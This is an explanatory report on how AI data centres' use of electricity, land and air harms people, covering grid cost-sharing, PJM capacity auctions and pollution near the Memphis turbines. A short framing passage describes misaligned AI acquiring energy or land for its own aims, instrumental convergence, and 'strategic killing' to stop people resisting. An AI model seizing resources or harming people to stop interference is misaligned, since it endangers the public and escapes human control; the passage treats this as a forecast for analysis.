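# How AI's use of energy, land and other resources could harm human living conditions

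## What AI uses and how that use can harm people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and image generators run in data centres, large buildings that supply rows of computers with electricity and remove the heat they produce. A company uses these buildings to train a model, which can take months, and then to answer requests with the model for as long as it stays in service. Data centre construction is booming. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) that the capital spending of five technology companies exceeds the world's investment in oil and natural gas production.

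People also need electricity, water, land and materials, as well as breathable air and a livable climate. AI infrastructure can therefore make their lives worse even if nobody wants it to. A *side effect* is an unintended result of an action, whether or not anyone foresaw it. An *external cost* is a harm or expense that falls on people who did not choose the activity and are not compensated. When a nightclub plays loud music, the noise in the flat upstairs is a side effect, and the lost sleep of the family living there is an external cost.

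The harms under discussion range from higher electricity bills to an Earth that machine industry has made uninhabitable for people. Researchers can already measure some. Others are projections from economic models, and the most extreme are based on speculative arguments about machines that nobody has built.

### One request, from the chip to the power plant

When someone asks a chatbot to summarise a letter, the request travels to a server, a computer whose main chips do the enormous number of multiplications that a language model needs. Factories make these chips from silicon, copper and scarcer metals, and package them with very fast memory, which has been in short supply since late 2025. The IEA expects that shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. The power electronics around the chips depend on minerals from a few producers, notably in China.

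A simple text query to an AI model typically uses less electricity than a television does over the same period. The IEA calculates that if every conventional internet search became such a query, those queries would use less than 1% of the electricity data centres consume. Making a video, or having a model work through a long task in many steps, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy. The energy needed for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but total consumption has risen. The energy used by a single query is therefore a poor guide to total consumption, which depends on what people ask for and how often.

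Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Servers stand in racks about the size of a large refrigerator. By 2027, an advanced rack could have the same peak electricity demand as 65 households, according to the IEA, and could give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers. Fans or pipes of liquid carry the heat to equipment outside the building. Some of that equipment evaporates water, which saves electricity but draws on the local water supply. Closed systems that blow air past hot pipes lose little water but generally need more electricity to provide the same cooling.

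Data centres need land for the server halls, the cooling plant, the electrical substation and often generators and batteries. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power lines and power plants usually take longer to build.

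AI computing is hard for power plants and the grid to supply because a site's load can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. Operators install batteries to smooth these swings. Some developers build gas-fired generators beside the data centre when a grid connection is slow to get. The IEA estimates that these generators need 30% to 70% more capacity than the computers demand to supply power reliably. By 2030, 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation may power data centres, mostly in the United States.

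The emissions from powering AI depend largely on the fuel. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports that by 2030 the IEA expects natural gas to supply about 60% of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States, and coal to supply around half in China. AI therefore also uses the air and its surroundings, which absorb exhaust from the power plants and heat from the servers.

### Power and energy

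Power and energy are different quantities, and confusing them leads to large mistakes. Power is the rate at which something uses electricity at a given moment. It is measured in watts, kilowatts (a thousand watts), megawatts (MW, a million watts) and gigawatts (GW, a billion watts). Energy is the amount of electricity used over a period, or power multiplied by time. It is measured in units such as the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kilowatt-hours.

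A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours in a year draws about 1.1 kilowatts on average, since a year has 8,760 hours. One megawatt would cover the average needs of nearly 900 such households. One terawatt-hour would supply 100,000 of them for a year.

A data centre's capacity is the most power it can draw, and its actual use is usually well below that. The world's data centres now have a combined capacity of about 120 GW, according to Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), a Hungarian account of the IEA's latest annual outlook. At full capacity all year, they would use about 1,050 TWh, but in 2025 they used less than half of that. The gap exists partly because capacity has grown since then, and partly because operators request a large grid connection at the start and add servers gradually.

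### How much electricity data centres use

The broadest official figures cover all data centres, including those that handle email, banking, films and company records. Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to the IEA estimate in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. In 2025 they used 485 TWh, 17% more than the year before. The world's total electricity use rose by 3% in 2025, to the 28,600 TWh given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres' share rose to about 1.7%.

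In its April report, the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, around 3% of world demand. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published on 19 November, gives a slightly higher figure of 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The newer figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, so it is conditional on governments' existing and declared policies. The agency expects shortages of equipment and grid connections to hold growth back.

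Even with their electricity use doubling in five years, data centres account for only a small part of the growth in global demand. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast that total consumption will reach 33,600 TWh in 2030, some 5,000 TWh more than in 2025. Data centres would contribute about a tenth of that increase, less than factories, electric vehicles and air conditioning.

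The load from data centres is heavier in some places than the world average suggests. Close to 80% of data-centre capacity is in China, the European Union and the United States. In the United States, data centres may account for about half of the growth in electricity demand this decade, according to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026). In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more capacity than the peak load that local grids can now carry, though the IEA does not expect them to build all of it.

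AI-focused data centres use less electricity than data centres as a whole, but their use is growing faster. It rose by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030. They account for about 75% of the projected increase for all data centres. The IEA also monitors 93 purpose-built AI sites by satellite. Their estimated capacity grew tenfold in 24 months, to 17 GW in September 2026, and would reach about 50 GW on completion. The 17 GW figure excludes other data centres that also run AI.

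Published accounts often confuse figures for AI with figures for all data centres. Mint presents the 17 GW as the capacity of data centres worldwide, which is too low by a factor of seven. A physics paper, *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026), makes the opposite mistake. It treats the 1.5% share of 2024 as AI's own consumption, although that share covers every data centre, so its projection of AI's demand starts too high.

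Individual sites show how large an AI data center near a community can be. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which covers only AI sites, the largest in November 2026 is New Carlisle, a campus that Amazon and the AI company Anthropic use. Its capacity of about 1,037 MW equals the average draw of some 900,000 households of the kind described above. Colossus 2 follows at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene at 824 MW. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, would have about 2,263 MW in 2028.

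Epoch AI compares the sites with the city of San Diego, which draws about 800 MW on average, but the data centre figures show what a site could use, not its average use. The ranking also leaves out cooling, which adds roughly 20% at peak on sites run by the big cloud companies and about 40% elsewhere. The estimates come from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about 80% of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The gap between first place and third is smaller than that, so the order of the top three could be wrong. It is much more certain that several sites now draw power on the scale of a city.

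### Where harm falls and where it comes from

A data centre can harm people who live near it through its generators, fans, water intake and construction. It can also harm people who have never been near one, because it buys from the same markets and uses the same grid as they do. For instance, Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions* explains that the cost of new power lines and power plants can reach households throughout a region. *Resource competition* is the general name for situations in which machines' use of energy, land or materials leaves people with less or makes them pay more.

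People cannot move away from harms that affect the whole planet. The present concern is greenhouse gases. The IEA projects that emissions associated with data centres will reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector. If the industry grew far larger, waste heat would also limit it, because nearly all energy used on Earth eventually turns into heat.

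Harms at different scales need separate evidence. An industry that uses 2% of the world's electricity can still worsen the air in one valley, and a badly placed gas turbine is weak evidence about whether industry will overheat the Earth.

The harm may also have different sources. The most familiar is people's decisions, such as when a company picks a site and a generator, or a regulator decides who pays for a new power line. Competition can also cause harm when each company or country builds because its rivals are building, which can lead to an outcome none of them would have chosen. A third possible source is *misaligned AI*, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Such a system might take energy or land to further those aims.

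The scale of the harm doesn't depend on its source. Governments racing one another could in principle overheat the planet, and so could a misaligned AI. The remedies would differ, however. A regulator can change a tariff, and rivals can sometimes agree on a limit, but neither step would restrain a system that humans no longer controlled. The resource harms that researchers measure today come from people's decisions and from competition, while large-scale harm from an AI system acquiring resources for its own ends is still a forecast.

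### Indifference, strategic killing and hostility

Three further terms describe why an agent (a person, a company or a machine) might seriously harm people. Each term is defined by what the agent's choices respond to, so a machine without feelings can fit any of them.

*Indifference* means giving human welfare no weight, so that the agent harms people whenever avoiding the harm would require any sacrifice. For example, a landlord who bears his tenants no ill will leaves their heating broken all winter because the repair costs money and they have nowhere else to go. He would fix it if the repair were free or if the fine for neglect were larger than the cost of the repair.

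*Strategic killing* means killing people to prevent them from resisting, competing or interfering, rather than as an end in itself. For example, a burglar shoots a watchman who is reaching for the alarm, but would have walked past him if he had been asleep.

*Hostility* means wanting people harmed or dead for its own sake. For example, a man with a grudge might slash his neighbour's tyres at night, accepting some risk and trouble even though he gains nothing beyond the harm to his neighbour.

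Harm is a side effect only in the case of indifference. The burglar intends a death as a means to something else, and the man with the grudge wants harm for its own sake. Strictly, indifference means giving people's welfare no weight at all. A company that runs turbines near houses may give the neighbours some weight, but too little. That failing is more common, and law and public pressure can often correct it.

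The following chapters discuss five competing views of the danger. The first is that data centres already harm the public by raising electricity bills and damaging nearby air, water and land. Others reply that limited supply, rising prices and better efficiency can contain the harm, provided that regulators make the companies cover the costs they create. A more radical economic view is that machine industry may outbid people for energy and land once it grows quickly with little human labour. Some writers expect a slower change, with industry gradually serving people less although nobody chose that result. Many AI safety researchers argue that a capable AI may seek resources whatever its final goal, an idea they call instrumental convergence.

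## The case that households already pay for data-centre power

Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School, argues that ordinary Americans are paying the energy costs of the world's richest companies. He and his colleague Eliza Martin made the case in *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a report described in WWNO's *Power for data centers could come at ‘staggering’ cost to consumers* (2025). Regulators have traditionally let utilities charge all their customers for new power plants and lines because they assumed everyone benefits from a stronger grid. Peskoe and Martin think this assumption fails when a single customer needs as much power as a city. The utility then builds mostly for that customer, but under the old rule, people who never needed the extra capacity still pay much of the cost.

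Households can end up paying for data-centre power even if everyone involved obeys the law and means them no harm. A utility earns a regulated profit on what it builds, so it gains from attracting large customers, while households cannot switch to another utility's wires. When regulators divide costs among groups of customers, companies with large data centres can hire experts to argue for the split they prefer, as Fortune (2026) points out. Consumer advocates conclude that part of a household's bill now covers costs created by other people's computing.

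Households can end up paying for data-centre power through wholesale electricity prices, capacity auctions, and the rules for sharing the cost of new power lines and plants.

### Wholesale prices

Many utilities buy electricity in a wholesale market. For each hour, the grid operator ranks power plants' offers from cheapest to most expensive and accepts as many as it needs. The last offer it accepts sets the price for everyone.

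Suppose customers need 100 MW and the most expensive plant running charges $30 per megawatt-hour. A data centre then adds 5 MW of demand, and the only spare plant charges $60. The most expensive plant running sets the price for everybody, so the price doubles and the cost of that hour's electricity rises from $3,000 to $6,300. The data centre pays $300 of the increase. Existing customers pay the other $3,000, although they use no more electricity than before.

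In this example the data centre pays the full market price for everything it uses, so a company cannot rebut the argument by saying that it pays for its own power. The invented numbers exaggerate the price increase in an ordinary hour, when the next plant costs only slightly more to run than the last one. But prices climb steeply when spare plants are scarce, or when crowded power lines keep cheap electricity from reaching a region.

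Data centres may raise household electricity bills more through wholesale prices than through the cost of new power lines. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models the Texas power system with 371 announced data-centre projects added, which account for 38.9 GW of demand by 2030. In one representative case, household electricity cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or $164 a year for a home that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase, and transmission charges caused 32%.

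The increase shrank to 0.92 cents when the researchers changed the model to allow new gas plants near the data centres, and grew to 1.87 cents when they excluded data centres from the customers who share transmission costs. In this model, the location of new plants affected households about three times as much as the rule for sharing transmission costs did. All these figures are projections, and they will be too high if developers abandon many of the announced projects.

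The burden would also be uneven. HEC Paris' *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026) estimates that without new generation, wholesale electricity prices could rise by 20% to 40% in Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas. Losses outside the data-centre industry would still be less than 0.1% of US economic output, so a national average would show little of the problem.

### Capacity auctions

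A grid needs enough power plants to meet demand in the few hours of the year when it is highest. Some grid operators secure them through a *capacity market*, an auction in which they pay power plants to be available at those times. The plants receive this money on top of what they earn from selling electricity. The largest grid in the United States, PJM Interconnection, uses a capacity market. It serves more than 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia.

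PJM holds each main capacity auction one to two years before the delivery year. It forecasts that year's peak demand, adds a reserve, and collects offers from plant owners. It accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted plant the same price, in dollars per megawatt per day. The companies that supply electricity to homes and businesses then pay for capacity according to how much their customers draw at the peak.

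PJM buys for forecast demand, so a data centre can raise the price before it is built. ITIF, a technology think tank, accepts this point in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), although it denies that data centres must push up household bills. It blames the design of the market, since some other regions pay generators only for the electricity they deliver.

Prices have been high in PJM's last four auctions. The first two prices below come from the American Public Power Association, and the two most recent come from PJM (2026).

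| Delivery year (June to May) | Price per megawatt-day | Shortfall against PJM's reliability requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | None |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | None |
| 2027/28 (auction of December 2025) | $333.44 | 6,517 MW |
| 2028/29 (auction of July 2026) | $325.00 | 6,831 MW |

Tom's Guide, citing Reuters, puts the price increase at roughly 1,000% in two years, which implies a price of about $30 before the surge. Total payments rose from between $2.2 billion and $3.9 billion an auction to between $14.7 billion and $16.4 billion, according to mestes's newsletter post *PJM ONCE AGAIN FAILED TO ACQUIRE THE CAPACITY IT SAYS IT NEEDS*. The last three prices would have been higher without a price ceiling that federal regulators approved. PJM simulated the July auction without the ceiling and got a price of $554.72, according to Phillips's *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data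 Centers Built Elsewhere*.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $29.4 billion of the costs of these four auctions to data centres, including $6.3 billion from the July auction. The $29.4 billion is nearly half of the $63.6 billion total given by Howland (2026) in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*. Data centres' share of these costs is much larger than their share of PJM's demand because, as in the wholesale example, extra demand raises the price of all the capacity that PJM buys.

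Households bear only part of the $29.4 billion, because factories, shops and the data centres themselves also pay for capacity. PJM warns that the auction totals overstate what customers pay, because some suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price. Phillips adds that the $6.3 billion was a preliminary figure, and that Joseph Bowring, who leads the monitoring firm behind the estimate, has argued for a separate auction for data centres.

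### What the auction price means for one home

At the record price of $333.44 per MW-day, capacity for a home that draws 3 kW (0.003 MW) when grid demand peaks costs about $1 a day, or $365 a year. At the earlier price of about $30, it cost 9 cents a day, or $33 a year. The increase is about $330 a year.

The home's bill can change by a different amount. The record price applies only from June 2027, and most of the increase came earlier, when the price of $269.92 took effect in June 2025. Some suppliers are hedged against the auction. Utilities can also divide wholesale costs unevenly among homes, shops and factories, and state regulators can change the split. Data centres did not cause all of the change in price. PJM once estimated that rising capacity costs could add 1.5% to 5% to some household bills, according to Tom's Guide.

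Some customers have seen an increase similar in size to the one calculated here. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AEP Ohio told its residential customers to expect bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres.

Monitoring Analytics' *MARKET MONITOR FINDS PJM WHOLESALE ELECTRICITY MARKETS COMPETITIVE* (2026) offers a better guide to the part that data centres caused. It compares the actual cost of wholesale power in the first half of 2026, $114.50 per megawatt-hour, with the $103.40 it would have cost if the capacity market had not included data centres. The difference is $11.11 after rounding. A home that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $111 more if its supplier passed on the full amount. It could pay even more, since homes tend to use a large part of their electricity at peak times.

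The $11.11 covers only capacity and excludes any effect that data centres had on energy prices or transmission costs, so their total effect could be larger. But power in PJM has also become more expensive for other reasons. Wholesale costs per megawatt-hour rose by $38.34 between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and energy costs made up $23.47 of that. Part of the increase in energy prices came from fuel, and a larger part came from penalties that the market adds when power lines are overloaded. Data centres may have contributed to the overloading, but the monitor gives no figure for that.

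### Whether the lights stay on

PJM aims to hold enough capacity that a shortage should occur only once in ten years. According to PJM, its December 2025 auction was the first to miss that target since auctions began in 2007, and the July 2026 auction missed it by more. The shortfall and the price ceiling together mean that customers are paying nearly the highest prices on record for a less secure supply than PJM considers sufficient.

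High prices have so far attracted little new supply. The auction for 2026/27 brought in nearly 2,700 MW of new plants and upgrades, while forecast peak demand rose by more than 5,400 MW. Phillips reports that the July 2026 auction brought in 525 MW.

PJM says the shortfall means smaller reserves and more risk, but doesn't necessarily mean it will fail to supply its customers. It still expects a reserve of 14.7% in 2028/29. The measured effect is a gap in promised capacity for future years, and no blackout figures yet show that data centres have made household supply less reliable.

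PJM plans to buy the missing 6,831 MW in a special procurement with 15-year contracts. Maryland's Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's utility customers, estimated that the original plan could add up to $10.63 a month to household bills in one part of the state and 39 cents in another. Those figures assume the maximum price and that households bear the entire cost. PJM has since proposed dividing the cost according to growth in large loads, which would shift more of it to areas where data centres are expanding.

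### Who pays for new lines and plants

When a utility builds a high-voltage line, it recovers the cost over many years through its customers' bills. Grid operators and regulators decide how much each region and each group of customers must contribute. They often base these shares on past consumption or past peak demand, which works well enough when everyone's demand grows slowly.

A data centre that has not opened yet has no past consumption, so the formula charges it nothing for a new line. Suppose a utility builds a line only to serve a new data centre, and the line costs customers $10 million a year. If homes used half of the region's electricity last year and businesses used the rest, homes pay $5 million. The data centre's share grows in later years as its consumption enters the formula, but it may never reach the full cost, because the formula divides the cost among all customers regardless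 of who made the line necessary.

Costs are shared this way because a new line usually makes supply more reliable or cheaper for other customers in the area, which the World Economic Forum (2025) describes as a long-held finding. It also accepts that a line designed around one very large customer may not benefit others in this way.

Mike Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, searched utility documents for power lines that directly serve data centres. He found $4.3 billion in connection costs for these lines across seven PJM states, as he explains in EnergySage's *This scientist added up what AI is costing you*. Counting only these lines avoids much of the guesswork about who needed a general upgrade. Data centres had to pay for their own connection in only 5% of the projects, according to Energy Central's *The real cost of connecting data centers to the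 grid*. The $4.3 billion is the total construction cost, which customers will pay off over decades.

Customers also pay for grid investment that serves data centres in other states. The Maryland People's Counsel has complained to federal regulators that PJM's rules assign the state's customers $2 billion of transmission investment that data centres made necessary. It expects this to add $1.6 billion to their bills over ten years. David Lapp, who heads the office, said, "Hardly any of these data centers are located in Maryland."

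A utility may offer a data centre a special contract with its own price, and the public often cannot see the terms. According to Brookings' *Confronting and addressing rising energy bills linked to data centers*, this confidentiality makes it difficult to tell how much of the grid's expansion the public is paying for. Martin argues in Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025) that utilities have shifted costs to the public in this way before, and mentions a case involving the utility Duke. She thinks it reasonable to infer from this history that the same is happening with data centres. Dominion, a utility that serves many of Virginia's data centres, replies that the state sets its rates through an open process.

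Households also face a risk if a developer cancels a planned data centre, or if the centre closes after a few years. The utility may already have built infrastructure to supply it, and will then spread the remaining cost over its other customers, as the University of Florida explains.

### The Cornell study of four grids

Fengqi You and other researchers at Cornell University published the broadest attempt to measure who pays for data-centre power in *Nature Energy* on 9 November 2026. Their study covers about 4,000 existing and proposed data centres and four grids, which serve areas including northern Virginia, the Midwest, the Dallas–Fort Worth region of Texas, and the southern San Francisco Bay Area.

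The researchers compared growth in demand with the projects that grid operators approved between 2020 and 2025 to see how much cost each group of customers caused and how much it had to pay. According to Kantra, in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*, data centres caused $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs in 2025 and paid $3.12 billion, or 38%. Other customers paid the remaining $5.13 billion.

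Total spending on the four grids rose from $2 billion in 2020 to $34.2 billion in 2025, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*. Households caused just under $3.5 billion of the 2025 total but were billed more than $16 billion.

Critics can blame data centres for only part of what households overpaid. Households paid at least $12.5 billion more than the costs they caused, while data centres paid $5.13 billion less than the costs they caused. Even if households had covered the data centres' entire shortfall, that would explain only about two-fifths of the households' overpayment. The rest must come from costs that other customers caused and did not pay. The cost-sharing rules put households in general at a disadvantage, and data centres have made this existing problem bigger.

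The study also estimates that by 2025 data centres had raised wholesale prices by almost 20% in the southern Bay Area, nearly 17% in Dallas–Fort Worth and 15% in Virginia. It found no clear increase in New York or New England, where there are few data centres. Prices rose most where the grid was already stretched, which fits the mechanism. Household bills rose by smaller percentages because they also include charges for local wires and other services.

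Rural and poorer households carried a heavier burden. According to Kantra, the share of households whose energy bills exceed 6% of their income grew 76% more in rural areas than in cities. CBS News describes the 76% as a gap between increases in energy costs, which is a different measure. A small rise in costs can push many households past 6% if they were already close to it. For example, a household with an income of $20,000 and energy bills of $1,150 spends 5.75% of its income on energy, and another $111 a year would take it past 6%.

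West Virginia and Ohio were among the states with the largest cost increases, though reported use of generative AI there is among the lowest. Their residents are paying for a service they use less than others do. They may gain in other ways, since the researchers estimate that each gigawatt of data-centre capacity could support about 15,000 jobs across the economy. Each dollar of state incentives returned anywhere from $2 of workers' income in Virginia to $180 in California.

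Much of the grid spending might be avoidable. Data centres could reduce the need for upgrades by using less power during only 22 hours of peak demand a year (0.25% of the time). Companies with sites in several regions could move some computing to another region during those hours. However, other modelling suggests that flexibility would recover only part of the cost. *Flexible data centers reduce power system costs but can increase emissions* found that growth in data centres could raise the total cost of the Texas power system by up to 30%, and that flexible operation cut costs by at most 5%.

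The Cornell results depend on a comparison with a hypothetical grid that has no data-centre growth. Assigning the cost of a line to one group also takes judgement when the line replaces old equipment or benefits neighbours too. The 38% is for 2025 alone, and it could rise over the decades the assets last as new data centres build up a record of consumption. The study covers data centres of every kind, so AI is responsible for only part of the cost.

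### What has shown up in bills

Researchers who start from retail prices find smaller effects. Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, studied 385 data centres and the 42 utilities that serve them. They estimate that data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, according to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. That is $17 a year for the home in the earlier example, or about 4% of the rise in residential prices. They put the increase in industrial prices at $5.40 per megawatt-hour, about 15% of the total rise.

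Researchers at Rutgers (2026) found an increase in household bills of about $0.90 a month in a like-for-like comparison, or $1.84 after accounting for local incomes. Neither result was statistically significant, so chance could explain both. They found some larger bills four to five years after a data centre opened, but few places in their data had records that long.

Timing explains part of the gap between $17 a year and the $111 derived from the monitor's figures. PJM's higher capacity prices reached customers only in June 2025, near the end of the period that Rana and his colleagues studied, and utilities take years to add construction costs to their rates. The $111 is also higher because it applies to PJM, where supply is unusually tight.

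Some studies, including EPRI's *Have data centers raised your electric bill* (2026), even find that large new customers lower other people's rates by sharing the grid's fixed costs. *AI for AI* (2026) counters that such studies rest on years when the grid had power to spare, and predicts that rising wholesale prices will outweigh the savings once supply is tight. PJM's shortfalls suggest that its region has reached that point, but they do not show that the rest of the country has.

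### What a higher bill does to a household

An extra $10 a month is a nuisance to a well-off family, but a poor family may have to choose between paying the bill late and heating or cooling the home less. If the family falls too far behind, the utility can cut off its power, leaving it without lights, a refrigerator and often heating. An unheated home in winter or an uncooled one in a heatwave can be dangerous for old people, babies and anyone who is ill.

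Even before the data-centre boom, one in four American households had trouble paying for energy or keeping their home at a safe temperature, according to EESI, an environmental policy institute. About 21 million households, one in six, are behind on their utility bills. Their combined debt grew from about $15 billion in early 2022 to $25 billion in June 2025, and utilities cut off supply about 3.5 million times in a year.

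In PJM's region, data centres cannot have caused much of that debt by raising capacity prices, because the first of the high prices took effect in the same month that the debt count ended. Inflation, an ageing grid and other causes contributed everywhere. No study yet shows how many families have lost their electricity, or gone without heating, because of data centres. The evidence supports the weaker claim that data centres raise costs in some regions, and that an added cost does most harm to families already in arrears.

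The concern extends beyond the United States. Energy poverty, the inability to afford the energy needed at home, is rising faster in Sweden than anywhere else in the European Union, according to *A call for power* (von Platten, 2026). Von Platten spoke to a man whose electricity bills in February exceeded his pension. Data centres are taking up a growing share of the Swedish grid, but the country also has capacity shortages, regional imbalances and sharp price peaks, and it is impossible to tell from his bill alone how much each contributed.

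## The case that data centres harm their neighbours' air, water and land

A data centre that brings its own power plant puts less strain on the grid, so its neighbours' electricity bills may rise less. In the Texas model described earlier, allowing new gas plants near the data centres cut the added cost to households by almost half. But the people who live beside such a plant breathe its exhaust. Public-health researchers and affected communities argue that the savings don't justify the harm, because a lower electricity rate does not undo the asthma attacks, lost sleep and early deaths that particular people suffer. The people who save money can also be different from those who are harmed, since the savings are spread across the grid while the pollution goes wherever the wind carries it.

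### How exhaust makes people ill

A gas turbine burns fuel at such a high temperature that nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine to form nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide, together called NOx. Nitrogen dioxide irritates the lungs. In sunlight, NOx reacts with other vapours to form ozone, which also irritates the lungs. Over several hours, some of the NOx turns into nitric acid, which combines with ammonia in the air to form tiny solid particles of nitrate.

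These specks are fine particles, or PM2.5, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and can travel deep into the lungs. Data centres' backup diesel generators also emit NOx, along with soot that is already PM2.5. Coal plants add sulphur dioxide, which forms sulphate particles.

Nobody can trace a heart attack to one turbine, so researchers estimate deaths in three steps. First they work out how much a source emits. Then they use a model of wind and chemistry to calculate how much this adds to pollution in each county. Finally, they estimate the resulting deaths with a formula from studies that followed large groups of people for years and compared death rates in cleaner and dirtier air.

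COBRA, a screening model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), multiplies a county's death rate by e^(βC), where C is the added PM2.5 in micrograms per cubic metre. The model uses a low β of 0.00639 and a high β of 0.01133, so one extra microgram raises the death rate by 0.64% to 1.14%, or 6 to 11 more deaths a year in a county that has 1,000. A single plant usually adds far less than a microgram, and its estimated death toll comes from very small increases in risk across millions of people. The EPA assumes that no level of PM2.5 is safe, so the formula predicts some deaths even where the air meets the legal standard.

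### The estimate for the whole United States

The main national estimate comes from *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), first circulated as *The Unpaid Toll*. It attributes to data centres a share of each grid region's power-plant pollution equal to their share of the region's electricity use. It then adds pollution from their backup generators, assuming these emit 10% of what their permits allow. Virginia's generators emitted about 7% of their permitted amount in 2023, mostly during maintenance.

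The latest version of the study gives these results, with low and high estimates in brackets:

| Year | Health cost in billions of dollars | Deaths | Average cost per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.7 (5.0–8.3) | 433 (320–546) | $47 |
| 2028, low growth | 11.7 (8.9–14.4) | 705 (529–880) | $79 |
| 2028, high growth | 20.9 (16.0–25.9) | 1,262 (947–1,576) | $142 |

Data centres spent about $15.1 billion on electricity in 2023, and each dollar came with about 44 cents of harm to other people's health. The total health cost was only 1.3% of that from all the fuel Americans burn outside vehicles. Most of that cost is the value economists put on avoiding early deaths. Nobody is billed for it, and it can't simply be added to the electricity costs in the last section.

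The cost varies widely by county. In the worst-affected county it was roughly $330 per household, about seven times the national average. Several of the hardest-hit counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants generate power for data centres in neighbouring Virginia. West Virginians also had some of the largest increases in grid costs, so some of them bear both costs for computing that happens elsewhere.

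Power plants cause more than 90% of the estimated harm, and many of them are far from any data centre. The diesel generators are closer, but their pollution also travels. Han and colleagues estimate that Virginia's generators cause 13 to 19 deaths a year, and that households in three Maryland counties bear more of the harm than those in Loudoun County, which has the most data centres in Virginia.

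The bracketed ranges are too narrow to capture all the uncertainty. COBRA's pollution figures reflect regulations as of May 2018, and power plants have changed since then. Assigning pollution to data centres in proportion to their share of electricity use is also a convention. New data centres cause more harm than this average suggests if they keep an old coal plant open, and less if developers build solar farms to supply them. The study probably supports a figure in the hundreds of deaths for 2023, for data centres of every kind, but little more precision.

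Operators could reduce the harm by moving computing work to places where generating electricity does less damage. In a simulation of one technology company's 13 American sites, this cut the health cost by 26% and the energy bill by 3%. But each simulated site could use up to one and a half times its normal energy. A company whose servers are already busy would have to buy more servers to do the same.

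If China's AI data centres rely on coal as heavily as the IEA expects, more of the damage there will probably come from sulphate particles downwind of coal plants, as it does in West Virginia. The American dollar figures can't be applied to China, because the number of deaths depends on how many people live downwind and how well each plant cleans its exhaust.

### The turbines outside Memphis

Researchers have direct evidence of pollution from one AI site, the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI. Its electricity comes from gas turbines on trailers just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. By summer 2026 there were 69 turbines, with a total capacity of about 1,770 MW. Only 14 had selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn most of the NOx in the exhaust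 into nitrogen and water.

*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide over Southaven between April and July 2026 with readings from the same hours and dates in the two previous years. It found that nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the turbines had risen by about half, after subtracting the change in the surrounding area. A second satellite also recorded an increase, the most abnormal change among 656 urban locations in the country.

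The turbines are almost certainly the cause. The increase grew as the company added turbines, and it stretched downwind of the site. Two ordinary power plants nearby would have needed to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause the increase. The researchers found no increase after construction had begun but before any turbines arrived.

About 116,000 people live where the increase was largest, two-thirds of them in Tennessee. Three-quarters are Black and 27% live below the poverty line. Many were in poor health before Colossus 2 opened. South Memphis already led Tennessee in emergency visits for asthma, according to *'How come I can't breathe?'* (Wittenberg, 2025). The same pollution is estimated to cause more deaths in such a place, because the formula multiplies the existing death rate.

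A satellite measures the total nitrogen dioxide in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so its readings don't show how much people breathe at street level. The nearest official monitors are 25 km and 28 km away, outside the affected area. Without ground readings, nobody can say whether the air in these neighbourhoods exceeds the federal limit.

How much the turbines emit is also in dispute. Qiang and colleagues estimate 216 kg of NOx an hour, based on each turbine's type and how much it ran. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used satellite images to estimate 870 kg an hour, give or take 165. That is about 19 times what they would expect from the 41 permanent turbines Mississippi has approved for the site.

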